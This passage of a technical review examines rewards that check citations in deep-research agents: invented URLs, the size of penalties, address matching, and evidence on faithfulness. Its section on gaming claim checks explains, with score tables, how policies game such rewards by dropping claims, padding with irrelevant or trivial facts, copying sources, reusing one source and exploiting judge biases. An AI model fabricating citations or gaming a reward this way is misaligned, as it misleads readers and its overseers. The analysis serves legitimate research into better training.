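About two thirds of the OpenAI agent's dead links had once worked, so the agent may have cited real but outdated search results. None of the dead links from GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o had an archived copy, so these models may have written addresses from memory, although the samples are small. The two deep research agents invented 10.7 percent of their addresses, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight search models. The agents' figure mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent invented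 a smaller share than most of the search models did.

The archive test can err in both directions. A real page that the archive never copied counts as invented once it goes offline, which raises the estimate, although Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. Some websites return a working page for every request, even if it only displays an error message, so an invented address there looks live and lowers the estimate.

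A working page can fail an automated check because its website blocks automated visitors. In a second test, on 168,021 addresses, 7 to 17 percent, depending on the model, returned a "forbidden" response, mostly from academic publishers. Rao and colleagues didn't count these as dead, and when they opened 383 of them in an automated browser, 99.7 percent belonged to working sites. A reward that treated blocked pages as invented would teach the policy to avoid citing journals. The addresses in this test came from the search tools' own records, but 8.2 percent didn't resolve, so even an address that a search tool supplies may be dead.

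Rao and colleagues also built a tool, urlhealth, that a model can call to test its links before finishing an answer. On 435 questions, the share of links that didn't resolve fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20 percent, mostly because of blocking and paywalls. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. The tool tests only whether an address works, so a model can pass by replacing a dead link with any live one.

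### Reports written without a search

Some invented citations arise because the agent never searches. Chen and colleagues gave several open-weight models a research question and a set of search tools, and every model sometimes answered without using the tools. The highest rate among the models was about a hundred times the lowest. A typical answer written without searching cited seven URLs. In one such answer, a model asked for Nordic leaders' views on the Arctic Council produced statements and a quotation, and cited detailed, dated Reuters URLs for them.

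Chen and colleagues count every cited address the agent never retrieved as invented. A model could remember a real address, but the log would still contain no text from that page. To correct the habit of citing them, they added pairs to the large model's preference training in which the better continuation called a search tool and the worse one answered directly. Ordinary code can pick these pairs because it only has to detect a tool call.

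### What deleting a false citation is worth

DR Tulu's citation reward combines the average claim score with the share of cited identifiers that exist in the log. The policy could respond to the invented citation in claim 6 in several ways.

| Change to claim 6 | Average claim score | Share of identifiers that exist | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: it still cites P9 | 0.444 | 0.8 | 0.587 |
| Delete the citation but keep the claim | 0.444 | 1 | 0.667 |
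| Cite P4, the history of the bus depot | 0.444 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Delete the whole claim | 0.533 | 1 | 0.720 |
| Find and cite a page that supports it | 0.611 | 1 | 0.767 |

Deleting the citation raises the reward from 0.587 to 0.667, although the report still states the survey result without evidence. This helps readers slightly, because they can now see that the claim has no source. It would be a bad place for training to stop, but the policy can get a higher reward by deleting the claim, and a still higher one by finding a real source.

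The weak point is that deleting the citation earns the same reward as citing P4. A developer could break the tie by subtracting a little reward for any claim whose source is irrelevant, as Thomson's weights do.

### Stronger and weaker penalties

Because DR Tulu's reward depends on the share of identifiers that are invalid, each invalid one lowers the reward less as the bibliography grows. Removing the only invented source raises the reward by 0.08 in a list of five, but by only 0.01 in a list of forty. The formula counts distinct identifiers, so citing P9 for ten claims has the same effect on the share as citing it once.

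Scoring the claim zero is weaker still if an uncited claim also scores zero, because the policy then does no worse by inventing a source than by citing none. Zhang and colleagues' reward has a similar gap. An invented address adds nothing to the pooled evidence, but it doesn't lower the reward if the other cited pages support the required facts.

A gate would set the whole reward to zero if the report contained any invented citation. Zhang and colleagues already do this for formatting errors. A gate penalizes fabrication heavily, but it has the same weaknesses as other pass-or-fail rewards on long reports. All the reports in a group may get the same reward, which leaves GRPO no differences to train on, and even a low error rate in the lookup can fail many flawless reports. OpenAI's agent cited about 41 addresses per report and invented 3.5 percent of them. Gemini's agent cited 113 and invented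 13.3 percent. If those errors were independent, 23 percent of the OpenAI agent's reports would pass, and about one in ten million of the Gemini agent's.

A negative score lets the reward distinguish one invention from ten. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford student project, tried this on a model that cites medical papers from memory, without a search tool. If an answer has $N$ references, and $k$ of its $|S|$ sentences have no citation, the reward is

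$$R=\frac{N_{\text{valid}}-2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N}-0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

An answer without references gets −1. Goyal added this rule to stop the model from avoiding penalties by citing nothing, but a mostly invented list scores even lower. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented 85.5 percent of its references and had an average reward of −1.56. Even the best version after training averaged −1.31, so it would have scored higher by omitting its references. It didn't learn to do so, perhaps because it rarely tried answering without them.

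Averaging also weakens the double penalty. A reference with probability $p$ of being real has an expected score of $3p-2$. If an answer's references average −1.5, adding another raises the expected average when $p$ exceeds about 17 percent. A fixed deduction for each invented reference would avoid this.

The training helped somewhat. On 40 test questions with four answers each, the share of invented references fell to 76.7 percent after 750 steps, and the number of verified references rose from 168 to 287. With further training, the invented share rose to 79.7 percent. A 70-billion-parameter model without this training did better than any of these versions, at 68.5 percent.

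The model also began to favour famous papers, which are easier to remember. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, it cited well-known studies of the drug's effects on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward checked only that a paper existed, so these off-topic references counted as successes. An agent with a search tool should invent far fewer references at the start of training, but it could learn the same preference if its reward checked only that the papers existed.

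### Preventing invented citations at writing time

A system can also make invented citations impossible. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper a passage should cite. The model's final answer must be a paper it has already retrieved and that the system has matched to a record in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers. The model can still choose the wrong paper.

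The program could give every log entry a short identifier and block any other identifier as the model writes the report. The Ostrey agent would then have to leave the survey claim uncited or cite one of P1 to P4 for it. If it chose the depot history, the verifier would at least have a page to check. Rao and colleagues recommend limiting citations to pages the agent has visited. They suggest that OpenAI's agent may already work this way, though they couldn't inspect it.

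This restriction covers only formal citations. The agent could still write "according to a 2024 residents' survey" in its prose, so the claim check has to include uncited text. The restriction also removes the need for a validity score, since every citation would pass, and the developer could give that score's weight to support instead.

### Thomson's validity, alignment and format rewards

Lawyers often cite a case by name as well as by link, so a list of permitted addresses isn't enough for legal research. Chen and colleagues' small model trains with several citation rewards that don't need a language model as judge. (One of them, diversity, discourages repeated citing of the same source.)

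Validity is the share of cited authorities that exist, so the Ostrey report would score 4/5. A program finds citations by markers such as "v." between the parties to a case or "et al." in a scientific reference. It then converts each citation to a unique document identifier and looks that up in a database.

Alignment applies when the model gives both a written citation and a link. Both must lead to the same document identifier, so a correct case name with a link to a different case fails. Format covers how the citation is presented, including the type of brackets, how several citations are joined and whether the address is complete. A link to a publisher's home page would lose credit for format even though the page exists. A correctly formatted citation to an invented case would earn full credit for format, so the format reward is useful only alongside validity.

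Finding a cited source in a database is weaker evidence that the agent read it than finding it in the tool log, because a model can cite a real source from memory. The worse McKenzie friends summary wrongly attributed a real case, *McKenzie v McKenzie*, to the practice note and gave the wrong page in the law reports. A database search by case name would find the case but miss both errors. The log would show whether the agent had retrieved the judgment, but a verifier would still have to check the statement about the note.

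The difference also matters when an agent should use only certain sources. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo et al., 2026) trains one agent to review conference papers and another to answer reviews, with a reward that checks citations against each run's log. The reviewer's search tool returns only papers available 120 days before the submission deadline, to match what human reviewers could have known. If the model remembers a later paper and cites it, a database check would pass the citation, but a log check should reject it.

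### When one page has several addresses

A log check can wrongly fail a citation if the report and the log use different addresses for the same page. The Ostrey agent might open the bus operator's annual report through a short link that redirects to a longer address. If the log stores only the long address and the agent's report cites the short one, a simple comparison finds no match. The program should therefore store both the address the agent requested and the address it was redirected to.

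Addresses for the same page often differ only in a tracking code, a final slash or a "www". A program can remove these differences before comparing addresses, but it shouldn't delete everything after a question mark, because on some sites that part selects the document. It also shouldn't assume that an address and the one it redirects to are the same page. If a council redirects all its deleted pages to its home page, the program would treat them all as one page.

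A paper's summary page and its PDF have different addresses and different text, and an agent may read the PDF but cite the summary page. Treating the two as unrelated would mean rejecting a citation that most readers would find helpful. Merging their text would let a claim pass when its support is on page 12 of the PDF, although a reader who followed the link would first see only the abstract. A program could group the addresses under one document but keep their texts separate, so that the verifier reads what the agent read. The texts of different versions of a paper also need to be kept separate, since the figures may have changed.

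Chen and colleagues handle variants by storing each document under a permanent identifier and adding every form of citation that has led to it. They keep only successful lookups in memory, so a temporary failure doesn't mark a real source as missing for the rest of the run. Goyal's program matches references by title, author, year and journal instead. On 47 test references, it accepted no false ones but rejected about 8 percent of the real ones. It had particular trouble with short titles, conference proceedings and preprints.

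A deep research agent can avoid most of these problems by citing pages with short identifiers. If the policy cites P2 and the program adds the address afterwards, the reward doesn't have to compare addresses. The program can also choose the most useful link for the reader, such as an archived copy if the original page is offline.

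## How models learn to game a claim check

A policy games a claim check when it raises its score without making the report better supported or more useful. This requires no intent, because GRPO reinforces whatever set the higher-scoring reports apart. The table shows how four changes that require no further research would affect the Ostrey report's score. The plain mean counts a fully supported claim as 1, a partly supported one as 0.5 and any other as 0.

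| Change to the report | Plain mean | Thomson's factuality reward | DR Tulu's citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Keep only claims 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add six true facts about the bus depot, citing P4 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Add six uncited restatements of claims 1 and 2 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Add six uncited statements of common knowledge | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.75 |

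The last two rows assume that Thomson's second judge promotes the restatements and that DR Tulu's judge marks none of the added sentences as needing a citation.

Researchers have seen most of the shortcuts below in training, although often in models that had no search tool. Repeatedly citing one source is so far only a risk that designers guard against. Several of the remedies tried so far just let models increase their reward with a different shortcut.

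### Saying less

Keeping only the two supported claims raises all three scores to 1, although the reader loses the cost of the scheme.

A model can quickly learn to pass a claim check by making fewer claims. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a check that fails an answer if any sentence lacks support. The pass rate rose from 20.6 to 51.2 percent, but the number of factual sentences per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6, and coverage of the points a good answer needs fell from 0.364 to 0.163. In early runs the answers shrank within a few steps, so the team gave a fixed penalty to any answer too short to judge. This sets a minimum length, but above it a shorter answer is still less likely to fail the check.

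Selecting training examples by precision can also shrink answers, even without reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, fine-tuning on the most precise of ten answers cut the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. When the team paired better answers with worse ones, it kept their lengths within about 10 percent of each other, because the more factual answer tended to be shorter. However, answers didn't shrink under reinforcement learning on Meta's precision term alone, which slightly favours longer answers.

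Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case when they reproduced FAITH, a method built around short questions. FAITH's reward model accepts any answer that appears within the reference answer, which favours very short replies. On biographies, the trained model averaged 0.6 claims per response. It had the highest precision of the methods compared and by far the lowest F1.

The obvious remedy is to reward each additional supported claim, but the bonus can easily be too small. Wang and colleagues added $0.1\log(1+F)$ to the reward, where $F$ is the number of supported sentences, and another 0.1 for beating the original model's answer. The distilled model still wrote only 8.9 factual sentences. Going from 9 supported sentences to 19 adds 0.07 to the reward, so it raises the expected reward only if the chance of passing the all-or-nothing check falls by less than seven percentage points.

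Rewarding specific content worked better. With half the reward for passing the check and half for covering the points in a rubric, the same model wrote 17.3 factual sentences and covered 0.457 of the rubric, and 49.9 percent of its answers passed. This nearly removes the incentive to omit things, at least for points in the rubric. The combined reward lowered Qwen3-4B's pass rate more, to 25.8 percent from 41.2 percent with the check alone.

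The rubric isn't enough without the check. When Qwen3-4B was trained on the rubric alone, it no longer gained by leaving things out, but it did gain by making claims it couldn't support. Its factual sentences more than doubled, to 36.0 per answer, while its pass rate fell by more than half, to 9.7 percent.

### True facts about something else

In an early experiment, Meta's team asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The list made the answer detailed and precise, though almost none of it was about Wildes.

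The team's remedy, the judge's bonus of 0.1, worked on average, but it leaves an incentive to pad answers on obscure subjects, where the model has few relevant facts to state. Suppose the model can state only one true fact about Wildes. That fact alone gives a precision term of 1/2, while adding forty true facts about immigration law raises the term to 41/42, or 0.98. The padded answer scores 0.38 higher even if it loses the bonus. If the model could already state twenty true and relevant facts, the same padding would add only 0.03, which is less than the bonus it would lose.

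Amatya and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their reproduction. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant statements, which they call "filler claims", even when it included the relevance bonus. Filler appeared in 36 percent of the trained model's biographies, which was at or near the bottom of the range for the methods that wrote long answers. Filtering out irrelevant claims removed 1.1 supported claims per biography from the trained model's output and 1.4 from the untrained model's. These results don't show that the model learned to write more filler during the short training run.

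A more direct remedy is to judge each claim's relevance. Chen and colleagues do this for Thomson, and in the second stage of reinforcement learning they also judge every sentence of the report. A sentence is "material" if removing it would change the advice, and otherwise "supporting" or "non-essential". The six facts about the bus depot would then lower the report's score, whatever their source.

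Such a judge has to be accurate, though. When people checked the relevance filter that Amatya and colleagues used, they found it was correct for 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed. A reward with that error rate would often penalise useful background. Thomson's materiality score is also an average over sentences, so a report consisting of a single material sentence would get full marks. Like the factuality reward, it has to be combined with the completeness reward.

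### Copying the source

A sentence copied from the cited page is almost certain to pass a support check. Pham and colleagues found that small models kept copying their sources even when each sentence had its own reward. Shao and colleagues say that copying word for word is a way to maximise citation precision, and argue that the negative criteria in DR Tulu's evolving rubrics can identify and suppress it. They don't measure the effect on copying, and their one measured example of a negative criterion concerns stray Python code.

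The mechanism could work against copying, because the model that writes new criteria can read the retrieved text alongside the eight reports. But the judge that applies the criteria sees only the question and the answer, so it has to recognise copied text without the original. Also, if every report copies, a criterion against copying doesn't distinguish between them, so the program discards it.

The policy may also have learned to copy before reinforcement learning began. In one of the sample answers that Shao and colleagues published from their supervised training data, a cited passage repeats 40 of a search snippet's 45 words in the same order. A developer who wants less copying should look at the demonstrations as well as the reward.

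Ordinary code could measure copying more reliably than a judge, by finding the longest run of words that a report shares with the tool log. Penalizing long runs would discourage exact copying, but a policy could avoid the penalty by changing every tenth word. The penalty would also need exceptions for quotations, names and legal wording, where the reader wants an exact copy. Copying does little harm to faithfulness. It mainly reduces synthesis, which a rubric can reward directly.

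### One easy source, many times

If a policy finds one page that is easy to cite, it can cite that page for as many claims as possible. Chen and colleagues anticipate this and add a diversity score, which they describe as a guard against padding. If a report cites source $i$ a total of $n_i$ times, and $|C_{\text{unique}}|$ is the number of different sources, the score is

$$D=\frac{|C_{\text{unique}}|}{\sum_{i\in C_{\text{unique}}}\sqrt{n_i}}$$

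A report that cites each source once has a diversity score of 1. A report that cites only one source, twice, scores $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, where a plain ratio of sources to citations would give 0.5. The square root reduces the penalty for reuse, but heavy repetition still lowers the score. In the Ostrey report, adding six facts about the depot means citing P4 seven times, which lowers the score from 1 to 0.75.

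The diversity score discourages citing the same source repeatedly, but it also rewards adding sources the report doesn't need. A report that cites one source four times scores 0.5, and adding three other sources, cited once each, raises this to 0.8. Thomson's factuality reward does little to stop the policy from choosing irrelevant sources, because it pools the sources in a paragraph, so a useless page cited beside a good one doesn't lower the reward. The diversity score can also penalize an honest report. If the bus operator's annual report is the best source for ten figures, citing only that source, ten times, gives a score of 0.32.

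This kind of repetition is easy to find in finished reports, but no one has shown that training against a claim check causes it. A sample DR Tulu report on a calcium-channel gene variant, published by Shao and colleagues, cites the variant's entry in ClinVar, a genetics database, four times. Each time, the citation tags enclose little more than the fact that ClinVar lists or classifies the variant. Larger claims about how the variant causes disease appear next to the tagged text but outside the tags. The supervised training data has a similar layout, so the reward may not be the cause.

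### A citation for every bare paragraph

The quickest way to avoid Thomson's "uncited" label is to add a citation to any paragraph that lacks one. Chen and colleagues attribute the rapid fall in uncited claims during training to this habit, and consider choosing a relevant source the harder skill. At least some of the added citations were relevant, since irrelevant claims also became less common.

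A larger penalty for irrelevant citations than Thomson's 0.05 would remove more of the incentive. Requiring each claim to have its own source, as DR Tulu's reward does, would stop weak claims from relying on a nearby claim's citation, but it would further encourage the policy to tag only its safest words.

A reward that counted citations without checking the sources would make the problem much worse. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a preference model only on surface features of citations. The preference model favored the output of post-trained models (those given instruction and preference training after pretraining) 86 percent of the time, and a test that held the number of citations fixed showed that it was rewarding quantity. When the prompt asked for citations, fabrication rose sharply in post-trained models but not in base models, a difference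 of 47.8 percentage points across twelve model versions.

This evidence is only an analogy. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven explanation, because models that simply follow instructions might behave the same way. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

### Padding with trivial claims

A model can raise its DR Tulu citation reward by adding common knowledge, because an uncited sentence that needs no citation gets full marks. The version that Zhu and colleagues use has the same weakness. Adding six sentences such as "A bus can carry more people than a car" would raise the Ostrey report's citation reward from 0.59 to 0.75.

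Such sentences lower the score under Thomson's reward, but restatements can pass by propagation. For example, "Ostrey's buses were free by April 2023" would earn a full point because it follows from claim 1. The small model apparently never learned to exploit this.

The closest evidence of padding in training comes from Wang and colleagues. When they rewarded Qwen3-4B for the number of supported sentences, it wrote 24 percent more factual sentences than before, but its coverage of the rubric fell by 9 percent. Whether or not the extra sentences were trivial, they evidently weren't what the questions called for.

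Li and colleagues add a length penalty to discourage redundant answers, plus a general quality reward. The length penalty discourages padding, but it penalizes a needed detail as much as an empty one, which brings back the incentive to say less. A cleaner solution is to leave sentences that need no citation out of the average and count repeated claims once. Adding six platitudes to the Ostrey report would then leave its score at 0.59. The policy could still present doubtful claims as common knowledge, so a developer would have to check how often the judge wrongly exempts them.

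### Playing to the judge

The shortcuts so far exploit the scoring rule, and most would work even if the judge never made a mistake. Others exploit the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. The biases include favoring long answers, flattery and assurances that the response is good. Hacking occurs when training increases the average of $B$.

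*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites He and colleagues, who saw models produce artifacts and long self-evaluations that fooled rubric judges. They proposed extra criteria that penalise such text. The rubric can also be at fault. *RubricArmor* (2026) presents two cases in which a poor response earns full reward under a rubric that a language model wrote directly from the question. It tries to close such gaps by evolving rubrics adversarially, but this, like adding criteria, depends on a person or model finding the exploit first.

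A claim check is partly protected against text written to sway the judge. If the Ostrey report ended with "Every figure here matches official records", a rubric judge might give it a higher score. A claim verifier would treat that sentence as one more claim, find no page to support it, and judge each of the other claims without seeing it. But the judge that decides whether an uncited claim needs a citation reads the whole report, so the policy can still influence that judge.

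DR Tulu's training shows that a model can earn a higher reward and still perform worse. Shao and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning on the original Qwen3-8B and on a version first trained on about 16,000 demonstrations of research. The run that started from the original model earned the higher training reward and made many more tool calls, but it did much worse on outside benchmarks. Training first on even 5 percent of the demonstrations led to better results than skipping that step.

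They suggest three possible reasons. The benchmarks use different criteria from the training rubrics, including criteria written by experts, and may test things that training never rewarded. GPT-4.1-mini scored the reports in training, while the benchmarks use several other models and prompts, so the policy may have learned to write reports that GPT-4.1-mini in particular scores highly. Finally, a weaker starting model may produce groups in which every answer is poor. The judge may then choose among those answers based on superficial features, which the update reinforces.

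Shao and colleagues didn't test which explanation is right, and only the second and third involve gaming. The result is also weak evidence about claim checks in particular, because the rubric supplied most of the reward. Each run also generates some of its own criteria, so the two rewards are hard to compare. Within a single run, a higher reward usually went with better outside scores.

A developer can look for this kind of gaming by having a second judge, with a different model and prompt, score a sample of reports without contributing to the reward. If the training score rises and the second score doesn't, the policy has probably adapted to the first judge. Exploiting biases that both judges share would raise both scores, and only human readers could catch that. If the developer added the second judge to the reward, the policy could learn to exploit that judge's biases too, and detecting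 this would require a third judge.

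## Whether reports become more faithful

An outside judge is the best way to find out whether a claim check works, but even with one, it is hard to attribute an improvement to the check. Developers usually combine the check with other rewards, and most of their models have learned from demonstrations how to cite before reinforcement learning begins.

### Citation scores before and after training

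The clearest before-and-after figures come from ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for synthesizing scientific literature. Its overall score averages rubric coverage, answer precision, citation precision and citation recall across 100 answers. Citation precision measures whether citations support the claims they accompany, and citation recall measures whether claims have adequate citations. Shao and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge for this benchmark and GPT-4.1-mini in training, so the gains below don't come only from learning to write what GPT-4.1-mini scores highly.

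The table combines their results with those that Zhu and colleagues list for earlier releases of DR Tulu and for their own agent, DeepRubric-8B.

| Model | Steps with a citation reward | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | None | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DR Tulu after demonstrations | None | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu, step 1,000 | First 650 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| DR Tulu, step 1,900 | First 650 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
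| DR Tulu, step 4,000 | First 650 and last 650 | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| DeepRubric-8B after demonstrations | None | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric-8B, step 75 | All | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| DeepRubric-8B, step 140 | All | 91.5 | 72.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision by 25 points and its citation recall by 20. These gains account for 11.3 points of the 16-point increase in its overall score. The rise in recall matters because a policy could improve precision by citing only its safest statements.

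Nearly all of this gain was present by step 1,000. Over the next 900 steps, with the citation reward off, precision fell by 2.0 points and recall by 2.4. Precision recovered in the final release, but recall did not. These changes could be noise, since the two published overall scores for step 1,000 (85.8 and 86.7) differ by almost a point. The decline that led Shao and colleagues to restore the reward at step 3,350 may have been larger, but no checkpoint in the table comes from that period.

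The demonstrations seem to matter as much as the reward. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on GPT-5.1's sample research runs for only 200 questions, which raised precision by 30 points, and reinforcement learning then added less than eight points. DR Tulu learned from about 16,000 demonstrations but started reinforcement learning with much weaker citations. Shao and colleagues found that using their full set of demonstrations slightly lowered citation scores, and that reinforcement learning made up the loss. Part of DR Tulu's large gain therefore reflects a low starting point.

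A system can also cite well without this kind of training. Ai2 ScholarQA, which runs Claude Sonnet through a fixed series of steps, scored 92.4 percent for precision and 81.2 percent for recall, ahead of every model in the table. OpenAI's deep research agent scored 77.4 and 43.1 percent.

Shao and colleagues also tested DR Tulu on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, a subject it had no special training in. The cited sources supported a much larger share of its cited statements than of the untrained Qwen3-8B's. This comparison leaves out the model trained only on demonstrations, so it can't separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the reward. The judge was also lenient when it had only a source's title, because it was instructed to accept the citation if the title suggested that the paper was relevant.

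### Dropping the citation reward

To measure how much the citation reward contributed, Shao and colleagues trained a model with it for 650 steps, then split the run into two branches that differed only in whether they kept the reward. They compared the branches at step 1,300.

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA (academic questions) | 71.0 | 71.9 |
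| ScholarQA-CS2 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench (general reports) | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the rubric reward, not the citation reward. The result supports this for general quality in the later part of training, but it provides little evidence about citations. Of the four benchmarks, only ScholarQA-CS2 includes citations in its score in this comparison, and its citation precision and recall aren't reported separately.

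Its overall score does rule out a collapse in citation precision and recall. Citations make up half of that score, so a ten-point fall in both would have lowered it by five points unless the other two components had risen enough to offset this. They had little room to rise, because at step 1,000 rubric coverage was already about 85 percent and answer precision about 95 percent. But a fall of three or four points in both citation scores could have gone unnoticed.

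Both branches had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, by which time it had converged. The experiment therefore tests whether a policy that has learned to cite needs the reward for another 650 steps, and it seems not to. It doesn't show whether the policy would have learned to cite as well without the reward. Each branch was also run only once, so a difference of 0.6 points in the average means very little.

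Another experiment by Shao and colleagues provides limited evidence about those early steps. To compare rubrics, they trained an intermediate version of the model for 500 steps with three kinds of fixed rubric. The citation reward was active throughout, because their ablation runs kept it on for the first 650 steps.

| Rubric | ScholarQA-CS2 | Average of the other three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
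| None (before reinforcement learning) | 73.4 | 48.5 |
| One generic rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 46.2 |
| Written from the question alone | 83.2 | 46.3 |
| Written after a search | 82.8 | 48.0 |

Scores clearly improved only on ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark that grades citations, while the average of the other three fell with every rubric. The two better rubrics raised the ScholarQA-CS2 score by more than nine points. If the starting model resembled the final supervised one, perfect rubric coverage and answer precision would have added only about seven points, so its citations must have improved too. The training questions were all scientific, like those in ScholarQA-CS2, which may explain some of the difference between the benchmarks. But the pattern would also fit a citation reward that had most of its effect early.

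Zhu and colleagues' ablations don't settle the matter, because they vary only the rubrics and keep the citation reward in every run.

### Claim verdicts during Thomson's training

Chen and colleagues tracked the verdicts on individual claims during the first stage of reinforcement learning for Thomson's small model. The share of claims that the cited evidence directly supported rose from about 47 to 65 percent. Uncited claims fell from 13 to about 1 percent, with nearly all of that drop in the first half of training. Irrelevant claims fell from 19 to 14 percent, and the share of partly supported claims hardly changed.

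Adding citations to uncited paragraphs could explain at most 12 of the 18 points of improvement, assuming every claim that stopped being uncited became a supported one. Most of the rest matches the fall in irrelevant claims, so the policy also seems to have become better at choosing sources.

The policy did not learn to contradict its sources less often. The share of contradicted claims rose to 9.0 percent about two fifths of the way through training, then fell to 0.2 points below where it started. The new citations may explain the temporary rise. A false statement in a paragraph without sources counts as uncited, but once the policy cites a relevant page there, the judge can mark the statement as contradicted.

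All these figures come from the reward itself, so some of the improvement could come from gaming it. If the true share of supported claims stayed at 40 percent and the verifier always rejected one supported claim in ten, the share of unsupported claims it accepted would have had to grow from 18 to 48 percent to produce the whole reported rise. That seems unlikely, but a smaller increase could account for several points of the rise.

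The policy could also have raised these shares by leaving out claims it couldn't source. The completeness reward, which measures coverage of an expert rubric, stayed roughly flat and rose slightly near the end, so the reports probably didn't lose much content. On legal research questions with expert rubrics, the finished small model scored 85.0, and the open model that Chen and colleagues started from scored 82.0. That gain reflects all the training they did, not just the factuality reward.

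### A test in a different system

Thomson's production system divides research among four components: a planner, a researcher, a document condenser and a reporter. In the second stage of reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues use a single agent for the whole job instead, because their algorithm compares several attempts at the same prompt. In the four-part system, each component's prompt depends on what the others have done, so the algorithm would need several fresh attempts at every intermediate step.

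They then compared the model from before reinforcement learning with the one trained as a single agent, running each in the four-part system. The trained model did better on five of six measures, with the largest gains in factuality and completeness. This is better evidence than the training curves, because the improvement carried over to a setting with different prompts and a different division of labour.

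The test still doesn't isolate the effect of the claim check, because the second stage of training also rewarded style, tool use and the relevance of each sentence. Only the small model was trained with the factuality reward, and the description of the test doesn't identify which model was used. The tested model may not have been trained with that reward, so the improvement might have come entirely from the others.

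For the large model, Chen and colleagues used their factuality judge to choose pairs of better and worse outputs for preference training. On held-out prompts, the model's reward for citation quality in deep research rose, both for a single answer and for the best of several. Claim checks may therefore be useful even when they are too slow to run during reinforcement learning, although the pairs also trained the model to do other things, such as search before answering.

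### Against outcome-only training

Comparing two rewards is more informative than comparing scores before and after training. Zhang and colleagues trained agents from the same starting model on the same questions, either with outcome rewards alone or with C-GRPO, which gives correct answers extra credit for well-cited evidence. The table adds the C-GRPO agent to the earlier comparison of 30-billion-parameter agents. It covers BrowseComp questions that all the agents answered correctly, with about ten required facts per question.

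| Agent | Pages cited | Facts with every name identified | Facts supported by cited pages | Supported facts linked to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Outcome reward only | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| C-GRPO | 4.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

C-GRPO led to 1.3 more supported facts per answer than the outcome reward did, but only 0.4 more than the agent had before reinforcement learning. On this measure, it mainly prevented the decline that outcome-only training caused. Part of the difference between the two training methods arose because the agent named more of the people and places in the question after C-GRPO. Of the facts whose names the agent had identified, the cited pages supported 71 percent after outcome-only training and 80 percent after C-GRPO.

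The measure follows the same steps as the training reward, so it favours C-GRPO. Zhang and colleagues had people check the judge's verdicts on citations for 164 facts, and 95.1 percent were right. But those facts came from ten runs of the model before reinforcement learning, so the check doesn't show whether the judge stayed reliable once the policy had trained against it.

Accuracy improved along with the evidence. With 128,000 tokens of context, C-GRPO beat outcome-only training across four search benchmarks by an average of 6.0 points for the larger model and 8.0 for the smaller one. On the report-writing tasks in DeepResearch Bench, the larger model scored 42.0 with C-GRPO and 39.3 with the outcome reward, but that evaluation didn't include a citation check.

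Zhang and colleagues also varied the reward for their 4-billion-parameter model. The averages below cover the four search benchmarks at the longer context length.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 30.3 |
| Outcome only | 28.7 |
| C-GRPO, evidence weight 0.1 | 30.8 |
| C-GRPO, evidence weight 0.3 | 36.6 |
| C-GRPO, evidence weight 0.5 | 32.4 |
| Weight 0.3, names not required | 34.3 |
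| Weight 0.3, links to the answer not required | 31.9 |
| Weight 0.3, evidence also rewarded for wrong answers | 27.1 |

The evidence reward has to be weighted about right, and an ungated version did worse than no evidence reward. However, these runs measure accuracy rather than faithfulness, and none removes the comparison with cited pages while leaving everything else unchanged. The list of required facts might account for much of the benefit, since it encourages the agent to work through the whole question.

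### Making accuracy depend on faithfulness

The reward in *MedAgent-R1* counts a correct answer only if the evidence passes the check, whereas C-GRPO counts the evidence only if the answer is correct. The paper gives the example of an agent that recommends the right heart drug but states that the drug cuts events by 38 percent, when the trial found 14 percent. A doctor who believed the higher figure might monitor the patient less closely.

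The agent searches clinical guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and research abstracts. It then writes a list of evidence claims with numbered citations, followed by its answer. For each claim $i$, an entailment model estimates the probability that each cited passage supports it, and $f_i$ is the highest of these probabilities. With $n$ claims, the faithfulness reward is

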